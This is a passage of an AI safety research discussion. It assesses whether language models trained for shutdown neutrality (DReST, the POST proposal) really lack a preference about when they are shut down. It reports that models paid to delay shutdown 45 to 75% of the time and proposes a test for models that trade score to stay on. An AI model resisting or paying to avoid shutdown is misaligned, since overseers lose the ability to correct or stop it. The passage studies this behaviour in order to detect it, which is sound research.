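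Some of their results count against a complete lack of preference. A neutral agent's decision to pay wouldn't depend on how much paying raised its expected score, but the DReST models paid more often on the main test than on the small-gain test (68% versus 45% of the time for Qwen3-14B). This looks more like a weakened preference for the higher expected score than like no preference. We would also expect models with higher neutrality, which randomise more, to pay less often. But gpt-oss-20b had the highest neutrality and paid 75% of the time, while Granite had the lowest and paid 66% of the time. The four models don't show the expected pattern, though four models with different starting points couldn't establish one.

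A stronger test would be to take a model that chooses early and late shutdown equally often on new tasks, then steadily raise the score it could earn with a late shutdown. POST requires gaps that no improvement can close, so the model should keep randomising however high the score goes. If it began to choose the late shutdown reliably, it would have at most a local gap, and a large enough reward could give it a reason to resist shutdown. A worse result for the proposal would be more capable models passing this test but still giving up score to stay on, because random choice would then not have produced the neutrality that is supposed to keep them shutdownable.
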